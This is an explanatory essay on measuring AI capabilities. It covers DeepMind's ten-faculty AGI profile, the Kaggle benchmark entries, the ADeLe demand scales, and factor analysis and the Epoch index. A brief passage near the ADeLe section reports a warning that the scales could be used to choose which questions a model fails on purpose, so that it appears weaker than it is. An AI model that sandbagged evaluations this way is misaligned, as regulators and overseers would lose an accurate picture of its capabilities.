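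| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards a goal | Planning; switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in a particular field | Mathematics; everyday physics; scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Working out what someone believes; negotiating |

The last two are composite faculties, which combine several of the others. For example, someone repairing a boiler has to see what is wrong, remember how boilers work, plan the repair and carry it out.

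Burnell and colleagues drew on neuroscience and patient studies as well as psychological tests, so their list includes abilities that nearly all adults share and that factor analysis would miss, such as detecting light and understanding that a hidden object still exists.

The faculties describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues follow human psychology and divide memory into three areas. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty, because the human division into short-term and long-term memory may not apply to a machine. They separate memory from learning, however. An assistant that never takes in a colleague's new phone number has failed to learn it, while one that knows the number on Tuesday but not on Friday has failed to remember it.

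Some entries fit awkwardly in the taxonomy. Language models receive text directly, whereas people must see, hear or touch it. The paper therefore requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Social cognition includes persuasion and deception, which the paper describes as potentially harmful. A system that became better at misleading people could thus score higher on social cognition, which a reader of the profile might take as a good sign.

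### Inside executive functions

The appendix divides executive functions into six abilities. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which an AI assistant finds substitutes for absent teachers.

| Ability | Definition | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | Setting goals and keeping to them | Keep every class covered while dealing with other requests |
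| Planning | Working out a sequence of actions | Decide whom to call first, and whom to call next if they refuse |
| Inhibitory control | Holding back a habitual response | Not book the usual substitute, who is on leave |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks or ways of thinking | Merge two classes when no substitute is free |
| Conflict resolution | Dealing with conflicting information or goals | Choose between two absence lists that disagree |
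| Working memory | Manipulating information internally for a purpose | Keep track of each teacher's remaining hours while comparing options |

Working memory falls under executive functions rather than memory because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. The paper puts deliberate control of attention under attention and control of one's own thinking under metacognition, but notes that psychologists sometimes treat both as executive functions.

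### Why creativity and speed are missing

The OECD gives creativity its own scale, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out because researchers disagree about how to define and measure it. A common definition requires novelty and high quality, but quality is subjective and depends on the field, especially when the work is unlike anything before it. They also suggest that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. Their framework instead covers some components of creativity, including cognitive flexibility, knowledge and problem solving. This makes the tests easier to score, but a publisher could not learn from the profile whether AI could write an original novel.

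Speed matters in every faculty. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But a system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection, so the paper recommends measuring speed alongside each faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give speed a tenth of their total score.

A profile also leaves out a system's propensities (what it tends to do rather than what it can do), such as its willingness to take risks. Propensities and capabilities are hard to separate in practice. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a 2026 talk by Kang and Aaron, who work on benchmarks at the competition platform Kaggle, Aaron says that some newer models play poker worse than older ones because they are more cautious. Their lower scores need not mean that they understand the game less well.

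### From test scores to a profile

The protocol begins with a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate a particular ability, so that a failure reveals a specific weakness. Evaluators should keep the questions private to prevent contamination, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people. They should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

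A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Finally, evaluators calculate the share of people that the system outperforms in each faculty. They can combine the task scores by simple averaging or with item response theory.

Suppose a system scores 72 out of 100 in each of three faculties, and repeated testing gives a margin of error of 6 points either way. People's scores follow a bell curve in each faculty, but the averages and spreads differ. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

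| Faculty | Average adult | Spread | System | People outperformed | Range with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60 | 15 | 72 | 79% | 66–88% |
| Learning | 70 | 10 | 72 | 58% | 34–79% |
| Attention | 80 | 5 | 72 | 5% | Under 1% to 34% |

The raw scores are identical, but the system is well above the average adult in reasoning and well below in attention. It could be above or below average in learning. The profile would therefore be misleading without the ranges in the last column.

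Repeating a test reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation in a system's answers between attempts. Even this can take many repetitions. Aaron reports that Kaggle's poker comparison needed about 400,000 hands to reach statistical significance. Repetition would not reduce two other sources of uncertainty that Burnell and colleagues name, which are poor or insufficiently varied tasks and tests that fail to measure the intended faculty.

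The paper describes three possible profiles: a system below the human median in at least one faculty, a system above the median in all ten, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten. It interprets the second as matching at least half of the people in the sample, but this is true only for each faculty separately. If each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 in people, a system just above every median would outperform only about 9% of people in all ten, because most people are above the median in at least one faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would outperform at least 90% of people in all ten.

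Percentiles work badly where people hardly differ. If 1,000 adults all answer 20 easy questions correctly, a system that gets every question right and one that gets half of them wrong both outperform 0% of people. Adding harder questions separates people, but it also lets a system make up for failures on the easy ones. Percentiles can also hide progress. A system that improves from far below the weakest person to just below them still outperforms 0%, and one that already outperforms everybody can't get a higher percentile by improving. Publishing raw scores alongside the percentiles would solve much of this.

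### Which people?

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to know how systems will perform in real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people gain in school and develop fully only as adults.

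In the next table, a system scores 76 on an invented mathematics test, and each group's scores again follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Average | Spread | People outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 15 | 96% |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 55 | 14 | 93% |
| Mathematics graduates | 80 | 8 | 31% |

Leaving out adults with less schooling makes little difference to this system's result. It could decide the result for a weaker system that scored 53, which is above the average for all adults but below the average for the educated group. Comparing the system with graduates gives a very different result. These effects would vary in size by faculty, since schooling probably affects mathematics much more than the ability to recognise a cup.

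The proposed baseline is reasonable for a general profile, and it is clearer than the standard used by Hendrycks and colleagues because it rests on real people's scores. But an employer who wants to know whether AI can replace an accountant needs to compare it with accountants, and no single group of experts would suit all ten faculties. Any sample also goes out of date because people's skills change, as PISA has shown for reading.

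### Testing the whole system

Hendrycks and colleagues turn off outside tools in their memory tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the tools and software that come with it, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and people never use the model on its own. Under this approach, a tutoring product that keeps notes on each pupil would get credit for remembering the pupils, even if its language model could not.

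Burnell and colleagues admit that this is like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, a history quiz tests how well it searches rather than what it remembers. The researchers have no general rule for this, and recommend considering each test separately and giving people the same tools as the AI.

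Even a small difference in software can change a model's result. Kang describes a benchmark that Kaggle published with one AI company. A competitor objected to its model's result, reran the test and published a much better result. According to Kang, the competitor had switched on compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long session, while Kaggle had not used it for any model. Both results may have been correct, but they were for different systems. A profile therefore has to state the exact set-up, or a reader may mistake a change in software for progress in the model.

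### What researchers have built since March 2026

The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real system.

Google DeepMind began by seeking benchmarks for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Its announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited the public to write them on Kaggle between 17 March and 16 April. Prizes totalled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

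One entry for executive functions, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tests models on assigning employees to shifts. Models get up to 100 points depending on how their schedule compares with the best possible one, which is computed by a program called OR-Tools. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift slots. The table shows the top four models on the leaderboard, all of which now have successors.

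| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

These results show where planning fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score of the four on small and medium problems but the second-highest on large ones. The published results include no human scores, so they can't be used to calculate a percentile. Human scores would also depend heavily on whether the rules allowed software tools. Hardly anyone could fill 3,360 slots well by hand, but a person with OR-Tools could find the best schedule, and so could an AI system with access to it.

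Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two creators, describes a farming game in which players gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, and continued building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake. In another set of games, players have to discover which creatures beat which in battle. Some leading models struggled, while all five human testers found the games trivial. This suggests a real difference between people and those models, but five testers are far too few for a human baseline.

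A metacognition entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested seven models on 100 questions each, in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and Gemma 3 27B scored lowest, at 0.30. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, so its results rank the models but don't show whether 0.58 is a good score.

nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was AI-generated. The article is an opinion piece that neither names that entry nor examines its questions, so it is weak evidence that the entry is a bad benchmark. Winning a prize also does not replace the independent checks that the protocol requires. Kang says that judging originality still requires human experts, and that getting them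 to agree takes further work.

In November, Google DeepMind launched *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions that models must answer correctly every time. It also launched another public competition, offering $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The exam's focus on consistency addresses a weakness of percentile profiles, which can hide occasional failures at tasks almost everyone can do.

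Other researchers have adopted the faculties' terminology. *Gubernaut* (2026) presents a controller for AI agents and uses the ten faculties to specify which parts of an agent's behaviour the controller affects. This is more precise than saying that the controller makes an agent safer. The study compares agents with and without the controller, so it measures the controller's effect rather than how capable an agent is.

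### Can a test isolate attention in a machine?

The Claude Haiku model's failure on the farm could count as poor planning, poor inhibitory control or a lack of flexibility. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, describe the same difficulty with reasoning tests, which a model may fail because of poor memory, poor attention or poor coordination between them. They propose 14 areas of ability in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom. The layers could help locate the cause of a failure, but they acknowledge that they have not tested whether the higher abilities depend on the lower ones in language models.

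Psychologists often isolate an ability by giving people two versions of a task that differ in only one respect. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in. They find this harder when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they have to ignore the word's meaning. Subtracting the result on one version from the result on the other removes the effect of general skills such as knowing the names of colours.

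*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 publicly downloadable models on text versions of the Stroop task and 12 other psychological tests. On the Stroop task, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when word and colour conflicted, while the models' fell from 93% to 56%. The models read a written label instead of seeing a colour, and they had no time limit, so the text version may not make the same demands on a model as the original makes on a person. The drops in accuracy can't settle this, so they don't establish that the models have a serious weakness in controlling attention.

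In another test, letters appear one at a time, and people have to say whether each matches the letter two places back. This tests working memory in people because the earlier letters disappear. The models could still see those letters, so forgetting does not explain why they wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models sometimes misunderstand this task.

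They also checked whether human cognitive categories help predict how models perform. They sorted the 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and metacognition, and set aside one family of related models at a time. They then predicted that family's score on each test, first from its general performance on the other tests and then with its scores on tests in the same group added. If the groups reflected separate abilities in models, adding these scores should have improved the predictions more than adding scores from randomly chosen groups, but it did not reliably do so.

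This is the most direct evidence against treating the faculties as separate abilities in a machine, but it isn't conclusive. The groups only partly match Google DeepMind's faculties, and each contained two or three tests. All but three of the models answered without reasoning first, so leading models may behave differently. If the result held for them too, a school could learn little from a system's low score for executive functions about how well it could arrange cover for absent teachers, beyond what the school already knew from its general performance. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how the faculties relate to real work, and consider it essential to test a system on the actual job before using it.

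## Rating what each task demands: the ADeLe scales

Google DeepMind's protocol requires tasks that each isolate one ability, but such tasks are hard to write for a machine. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) accept that most questions mix several abilities. They rate how much of each ability a question demands before looking at which questions a model answers correctly. They call the result ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. A revised version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* under the same title, with a long supplement that answers several objections.

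An ordinary benchmark score depends on the questions as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A teacher can't use that figure to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if she knows that the problem is unusually hard. Demand ratings could help her predict the result and explain it. If the problem demands level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is only level 2, the model will probably fail because its logical reasoning is too weak for the problem.

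### The nineteen scales

| Group | Scale | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in a stream of information |
| Cognitive | Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts and stories |
| Cognitive | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| Cognitive | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and generalising from examples |
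| Cognitive | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
| Cognitive | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and regulating one's own thinking |
| Cognitive | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
| Cognitive | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want and feel |
| Cognitive | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises |
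| Cognitive | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Cognitive | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding where objects are and how they interact |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology |
| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering |
| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science |
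| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge | What most adults pick up from daily life |
| Test design | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere |
| Test design | Volume | How long a competent person needs |
| Test design | Unguessability | The chance that a guess will be wrong |

The cognitive scales are based on the 14 abilities listed by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, which come only partly from human psychology. Zhou and colleagues kept seven of these, then split comprehension from expression, divided metacognition into three parts and separated logical from quantitative reasoning. They dropped vision and hearing because all their questions are text. They also gave memory and planning no scales of their own, which is harder to justify because a written task can require both.

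The other eight scales are additions. Five cover knowledge, because general ability alone doesn't explain whether somebody can answer a chemistry question. The last three describe features of a test that can distort its results. A model may have memorised a familiar question. Ten easy sums marked as a single answer are harder to get right than one sum, although they require no more skill with numbers. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 25% chance of being right. The scale for this last feature, unguessability, is a percentage and doesn't count as a demand, which leaves 18 demand scales.

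Each demand scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a description and three examples for every level. The next table quotes from the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction.

| Level | Part of the wording | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "no conceptualization, learning, abstraction, inductive or analogical reasoning" | Naming Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | "simple pattern identification or following basic instructions" | Continuing the sequence a, c, e, g |
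| 2 | "generalizing from a small set of examples" | Working out what a brolly is from a sentence in which Alice opens hers in the rain |
| 3 | "recognizing broader patterns, applying analogies across moderately different domains" | Finding tactics for Chinese chess by trial and from experience of chess |
| 4 | "creating complex analogical mappings across diverse domains" | Learning Go after chess, and seeing that a stone's value depends on the stones around it |
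| 5+ | "generating new analogical frameworks in real-time" | Designing a new electronic instrument after studying blueprints of synthesisers and amplifiers |

Zhou and colleagues wanted a one-level step to mean the same on every scale, which is not true of the OECD's levels. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) should be able to answer a question at a given level, or one in ten at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. For the knowledge scales, they thought of the levels as stages of schooling, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

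But Zhou and colleagues did not test the levels on people, and some of their examples break the rule. Far more than one adult in ten could work out what a brolly is. They also suggest that the Sally-Anne task may be level 4 in mind modelling. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds get it right, so an ability of 4 doesn't mean that a model matches the best person in a thousand. In response to doubts about the levels, Zhou and colleagues say that there are no true values to check them against, and that a scale is also supported if it can be used to predict which questions a model will get right.

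### From ratings to an ability score

The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks that a program could mark and that models like GPT-4 scored below 75% on. After they removed questions with doubtful wording or answers, 16,108 remained.

GPT-4o then rated all 16,108 questions on each of the 18 scales, giving 289,944 ratings. It received one question and one scale at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a level from 0 to 5. The human checkers took half an hour to an hour for 50 ratings, so people would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do them all.

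Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. Three of them rated each question independently, and they discussed it if their ratings were two or more levels apart. GPT-4o's agreement with the group's final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 generally counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another before discussion was 0.83. These results suggest that GPT-4o applies the scales much as the researchers do, but all five helped write the paper, so it remains uncertain whether someone outside the team, such as a school inspector, would read the scales the same way.

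Zhou and colleagues next had 15 language models answer the questions. For each model and scale, they worked out the share of correct answers at each level. They used a question for a given scale only if none of its other demands was higher, because failing a question at level 3 in logic but level 5 in chemistry would be weak evidence about a model's logic. They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the shares of correct answers, much as in item response theory, but for one model at a time. The model's ability is the level at which its chance of success is 50%, though in practice they use the area under the curve, which is nearly the same. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

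Unlike an average, this ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama averaged 62% on those questions. If somebody copied the hardest 699 questions 500 times, its average would drop below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Adding newer and better models wouldn't change the score either, whereas a factor analysis of many models can give different results each year.

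### One question, two models

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a model can judge if the conclusion of a pupil's history essay follows from the evidence. This task demands level 3 in verbal comprehension, level 4 in logical reasoning and level 2 in social sciences and humanities. The example omits the other scales for brevity.

Model A answers 88% of logical reasoning questions correctly at level 1, 73% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 27% at level 4 and 12% at level 5. Its ability in logical reasoning is therefore 3, the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. These results are invented and were calculated with the item response formula, using a = 1 and the demand level as the difficulty. The same formula gives the other probabilities in the table.

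| | Demand | Model A: ability | Model A: chance | Model B: ability | Model B: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 5 | 88% | 4 | 73% |
| Logical reasoning | 4 | 3 | 27% | 5 | 73% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2 | 5 | 95% | 3 | 73% |
| Geometric mean | | | 61% | | 73% |

Model A has the higher average ability (4.3 against 4.0), but model B is more likely to succeed because it isn't weak in any ability this task requires. The geometric mean is one of the ways Zhou and colleagues tried to combine the chances. It still seems to overestimate model A's chance of success, since good reading can't correct an answer that depends on a faulty inference.

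Their main predictor is a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. It learns from a model's earlier results which combinations of demands tend to lead to failure, rather than applying a fixed formula.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks themselves and found two common faults. Some benchmarks cover too narrow a range of the ability they are supposed to measure. TimeQA, for instance, is meant to test reasoning about time, but its demands are uniformly low. Others also require abilities they are not meant to measure. A set of questions from the Chinese civil service examination is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also has considerable demands on most of the other scales.

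In the 2026 supplement, Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why researchers could conclude both that language models reason and that they don't. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is nearly perfect on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, but solves only 13% of the hard problems in OlymMATH. GSM8K is at the low end of the reasoning scales, where the model can reason, while most of the hard OlymMATH problems are at level 4, where it mostly fails.

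Questions can be harder without demanding more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is the harder part of GPQA, a set of expert science questions, and AI companies often cite their models' scores on it as evidence of reasoning. According to the ADeLe ratings, it demands more knowledge than the full set but slightly less reasoning.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported 2025 paper, concluded that reasoning models don't really reason because they collapse on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to volume. A tower of seven discs takes at least 127 moves and one of ten discs at least 1,023, though no single move is harder. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the first puzzle 88% of the time and the second only 36%. This is a good defence of the model's reasoning, but the model would still be unreliable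 for long jobs that must be finished without a mistake.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues compared their random forest with two predictors that use a question's text. One is a small Llama model trained on the full text, and the other uses numerical summaries of the words. The table shows the probability that a predictor rates a question the tested model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The figures are averages over the 15 tested models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

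| What is new | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings are no better than the trained Llama's on familiar kinds of question, but they are better on unfamiliar ones, which matters to anyone planning a new use for AI. Their predicted success rates are also more realistic. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama. Training on the ratings took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama, although GPT-4o first had to rate the questions.

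Two further results make the advantage look smaller. In predicting the success of o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, on new benchmarks, demand ratings scored 0.71 and the trained Llama 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. The three test-design scales alone also reach 0.74 on new questions of a familiar kind, so a good part of a model's success is predictable without knowing which abilities a question requires.

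The third result comes from the 2026 supplement by Zhou and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. That rating alone scores about 0.70 on new benchmarks, so the full set of scales adds a modest gain of about 0.05. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals from recall to evaluation, did much worse than the demand scales.

Six of the 19 scales do almost as well as the full set on new benchmarks (0.74), so prediction alone doesn't require all 19. The better reason to use them all is that they can show where a model is weak. With only a difficulty rating of 4, the history teacher would know to expect trouble from model A, but not that the trouble is with logic.

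### Can GPT-4o judge the questions?

GPT-4o rated the demands, helped remove bad questions, marked answers together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. It was also the most predictable of the 15, at 0.88 on new questions, so the ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular.

Zhou and colleagues answer this by repeating the work with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. Its agreement with people was 0.83, its ratings predicted almost as well, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. A much smaller Llama model agreed less with people (0.74), and its ratings predicted somewhat worse. They also reshuffled the answer options of 200 questions, and GPT-4o gave nearly the same ratings as before.

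These checks mostly remove the worry about GPT-4o in particular. They can't rule out a misjudgement that language models share, and the human checks are weakest for the hardest questions, because some were beyond the checkers' expertise. GPT-4o and the human raters also clearly disagreed on some questions. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it 0, perhaps because they regarded it as natural science.

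### Demands that rise together

Many demands are correlated. A question that requires a lot of abstraction usually also requires a lot of logic and critical thinking. If all three are at level 4, a wrong answer counts against the model on all three curves, and nobody can tell which ability failed.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations come from their choice of benchmarks. They consider two scales distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. This is a fair defence of the scales but not of the current ability scores, which depend on the existing questions. They acknowledge in the supplement that the curves may be less accurate when few questions are high on one scale and low on the rest. Writing new questions of this kind would help more than further analysis of the old ones.

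The gain over a single difficulty rating suggests that the categories carry some information about machines. Hou and colleagues found no such benefit from their groups of psychological tests, but they were predicting scores on whole tests, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### What the questions leave out

The battery contains only text questions with one correct answer. It has no tasks involving pictures, robots or long pieces of work, and it hardly tests writing because the answers have to be easy to mark. Its results could help show whether a model can follow a pupil's essay, but they would give little evidence of whether it can write helpful comments.

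The text questions also cover some abilities thinly. Reasoning models appeared to be surprisingly good at mind modelling, but only about 300 questions support that finding. In one question, which both GPT-4o and the human checkers rated level 5, a celebrity will suffer whether or not she denies a rumour, and the model has to identify which statement must be true. This looks more like a logic puzzle than a test of social understanding.

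Very hard questions are also scarce. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, already answered 84% of the battery correctly. The 2026 supplement still profiles the same 15 models, but the best models of late 2026 would probably answer nearly everything correctly. Their ability scores would then be above 5, where no questions exist and the curve assumes that every model fails at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions, from 5 to 10+, for questions that reach the current top level. This would keep old scores valid, but someone would still have to write the harder questions.

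### Extensions, and the link to the OECD

Researchers have begun to extend the approach from capabilities to propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings to help measure them. Propensities need a different curve because more of a propensity is not always better. A financial adviser who takes no risks may serve a client as badly as one who takes too many. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's co-authors expects the extension to be useful in safety testing, but admits to probably being biased.

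Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could use the published scales to choose which questions a model should deliberately fail, so that its failures form a believable pattern and it appears weaker than it is. A regulator would therefore have to look for signs of deliberate failure as well as read the profile.

The metacognition scale is the OECD indicator most similar to ADeLe. Hernández-Orallo and Jiang Chen, who wrote it, also worked on ADeLe, as did Kyllonen. Both projects use the same three parts of metacognition and rate questions by what they demand. The OECD could also rate questions this way for its language and problem-solving scales, for which it already has plenty of test questions.

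It would have to choose a different pass mark, however, because an ADeLe ability of 5 means success half the time at level 5, while the OECD requires consistent and reliable performance. On a curve like those in the essay example, a model with an ability of 5 would succeed 88% of the time at level 3 and 95% at level 2, so a 95% rule would place it at level 2. Publishing the whole curve would avoid having to choose a pass mark, and a school inspector could see how often the model still fails at the level her schools need.

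## Single-number measures and forecasting

A single rating of a question's overall difficulty predicted models' success nearly as well as ADeLe's full set of scales. If models differ mainly in general strength, a forecaster could perhaps ignore separate areas of capability and track a single number. Researchers have used factor analysis to check whether AI results divide into such areas, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

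### One factor or several?

Ryan Burnell, who later worked on Google DeepMind's ten faculties, made the first attempt with Hao and colleagues in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for a large share of the differences between models. They labelled these factors reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting how a text continues). The labels fit loosely, since the comprehension factor also covered factual knowledge, common sense and some tests of deduction, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

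In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They sorted the tests into four areas of the CHC model: fluid reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The results instead showed one general factor common to all 12 tests and a narrower one that combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. Model size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor.

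The models in both studies are now obsolete, but the abilities of newer models look even less distinct from one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76 on it. The paper attributes this partly to the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

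Even a factor this strong predicts scores on individual benchmarks only roughly. Suppose models' scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. Among models of equal general strength, the standard deviation would still be 10 points (20 × √0.25). If the factor predicted a score of 60% for these models, about a third of them would score below 50% or above 70%.

### Why models have a general factor

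Factor analysis can find a common factor that is not an ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, a newer and larger language model, trained with more computing power, usually does better at mathematics, translation and programming because its developers spent more on all of them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to benchmarks, accordingly calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

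Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation comes from the calendar. Suppose scores in mathematics and reading correlate at 0.75 across models, and each correlates at 0.8 with release date. The correlation that remains among models of the same date is

(0.75 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.31

so most of the apparent link between the two subjects was shared progress over time. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes this kind of correction to real benchmarks, removing the effect of release date and, for some models, of training compute before repeating the factor analysis. The factors that remained after the date correction still correlated strongly with one another. Models therefore seem to have more in common than their dates explain, though it could be something as mundane as similar training data.

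Separate capability areas are still necessary because factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all the models share, such as the lack of long-term memory storage in both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ten benchmarks also don't test physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher. A general factor among language models is good evidence that a model that beats its rivals on one written test will probably beat them on others, but it isn't evidence about untested abilities.

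*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that many leaderboards make the opposite mistake, treating each benchmark as a measure of an ability unrelated to the rest. The factor analyses do rule that out, so a reader should not count a model's gains on ten written benchmarks as ten separate advances.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the differences in benchmark scores, it makes sense to estimate that factor directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Old and new models are seldom tested on the same benchmarks, because those that were hard for old models are too easy for new ones. Epoch AI therefore uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another.

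An invented example with three models shows how this works.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 90% | – |
| Model B (2025) | 98% | 50% |
| Model C (2026) | – | 80% |

Under the basic item response formula with a = 1 and the old benchmark's difficulty set at 0, model A's ability is 2.2 and model B's is 3.9. Model B scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 3.9, which puts model C's ability at 5.3. Models A and C never took the same test, but their abilities can be compared on this scale, and the formula predicts that model A would score about 16% on the new benchmark.

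The comparison depends entirely on model B. If contamination had raised its old score from 95% to 98%, model C's estimated ability would be almost a full point too high. With 41 benchmarks and many models, one such error matters much less.

The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.1, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scores 158.6. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, scores rose at a rate of about 15 points a year.

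Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) lists AECI scores of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model in December 2026. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, since OpenAI's o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index and 149 on Anthropic's.

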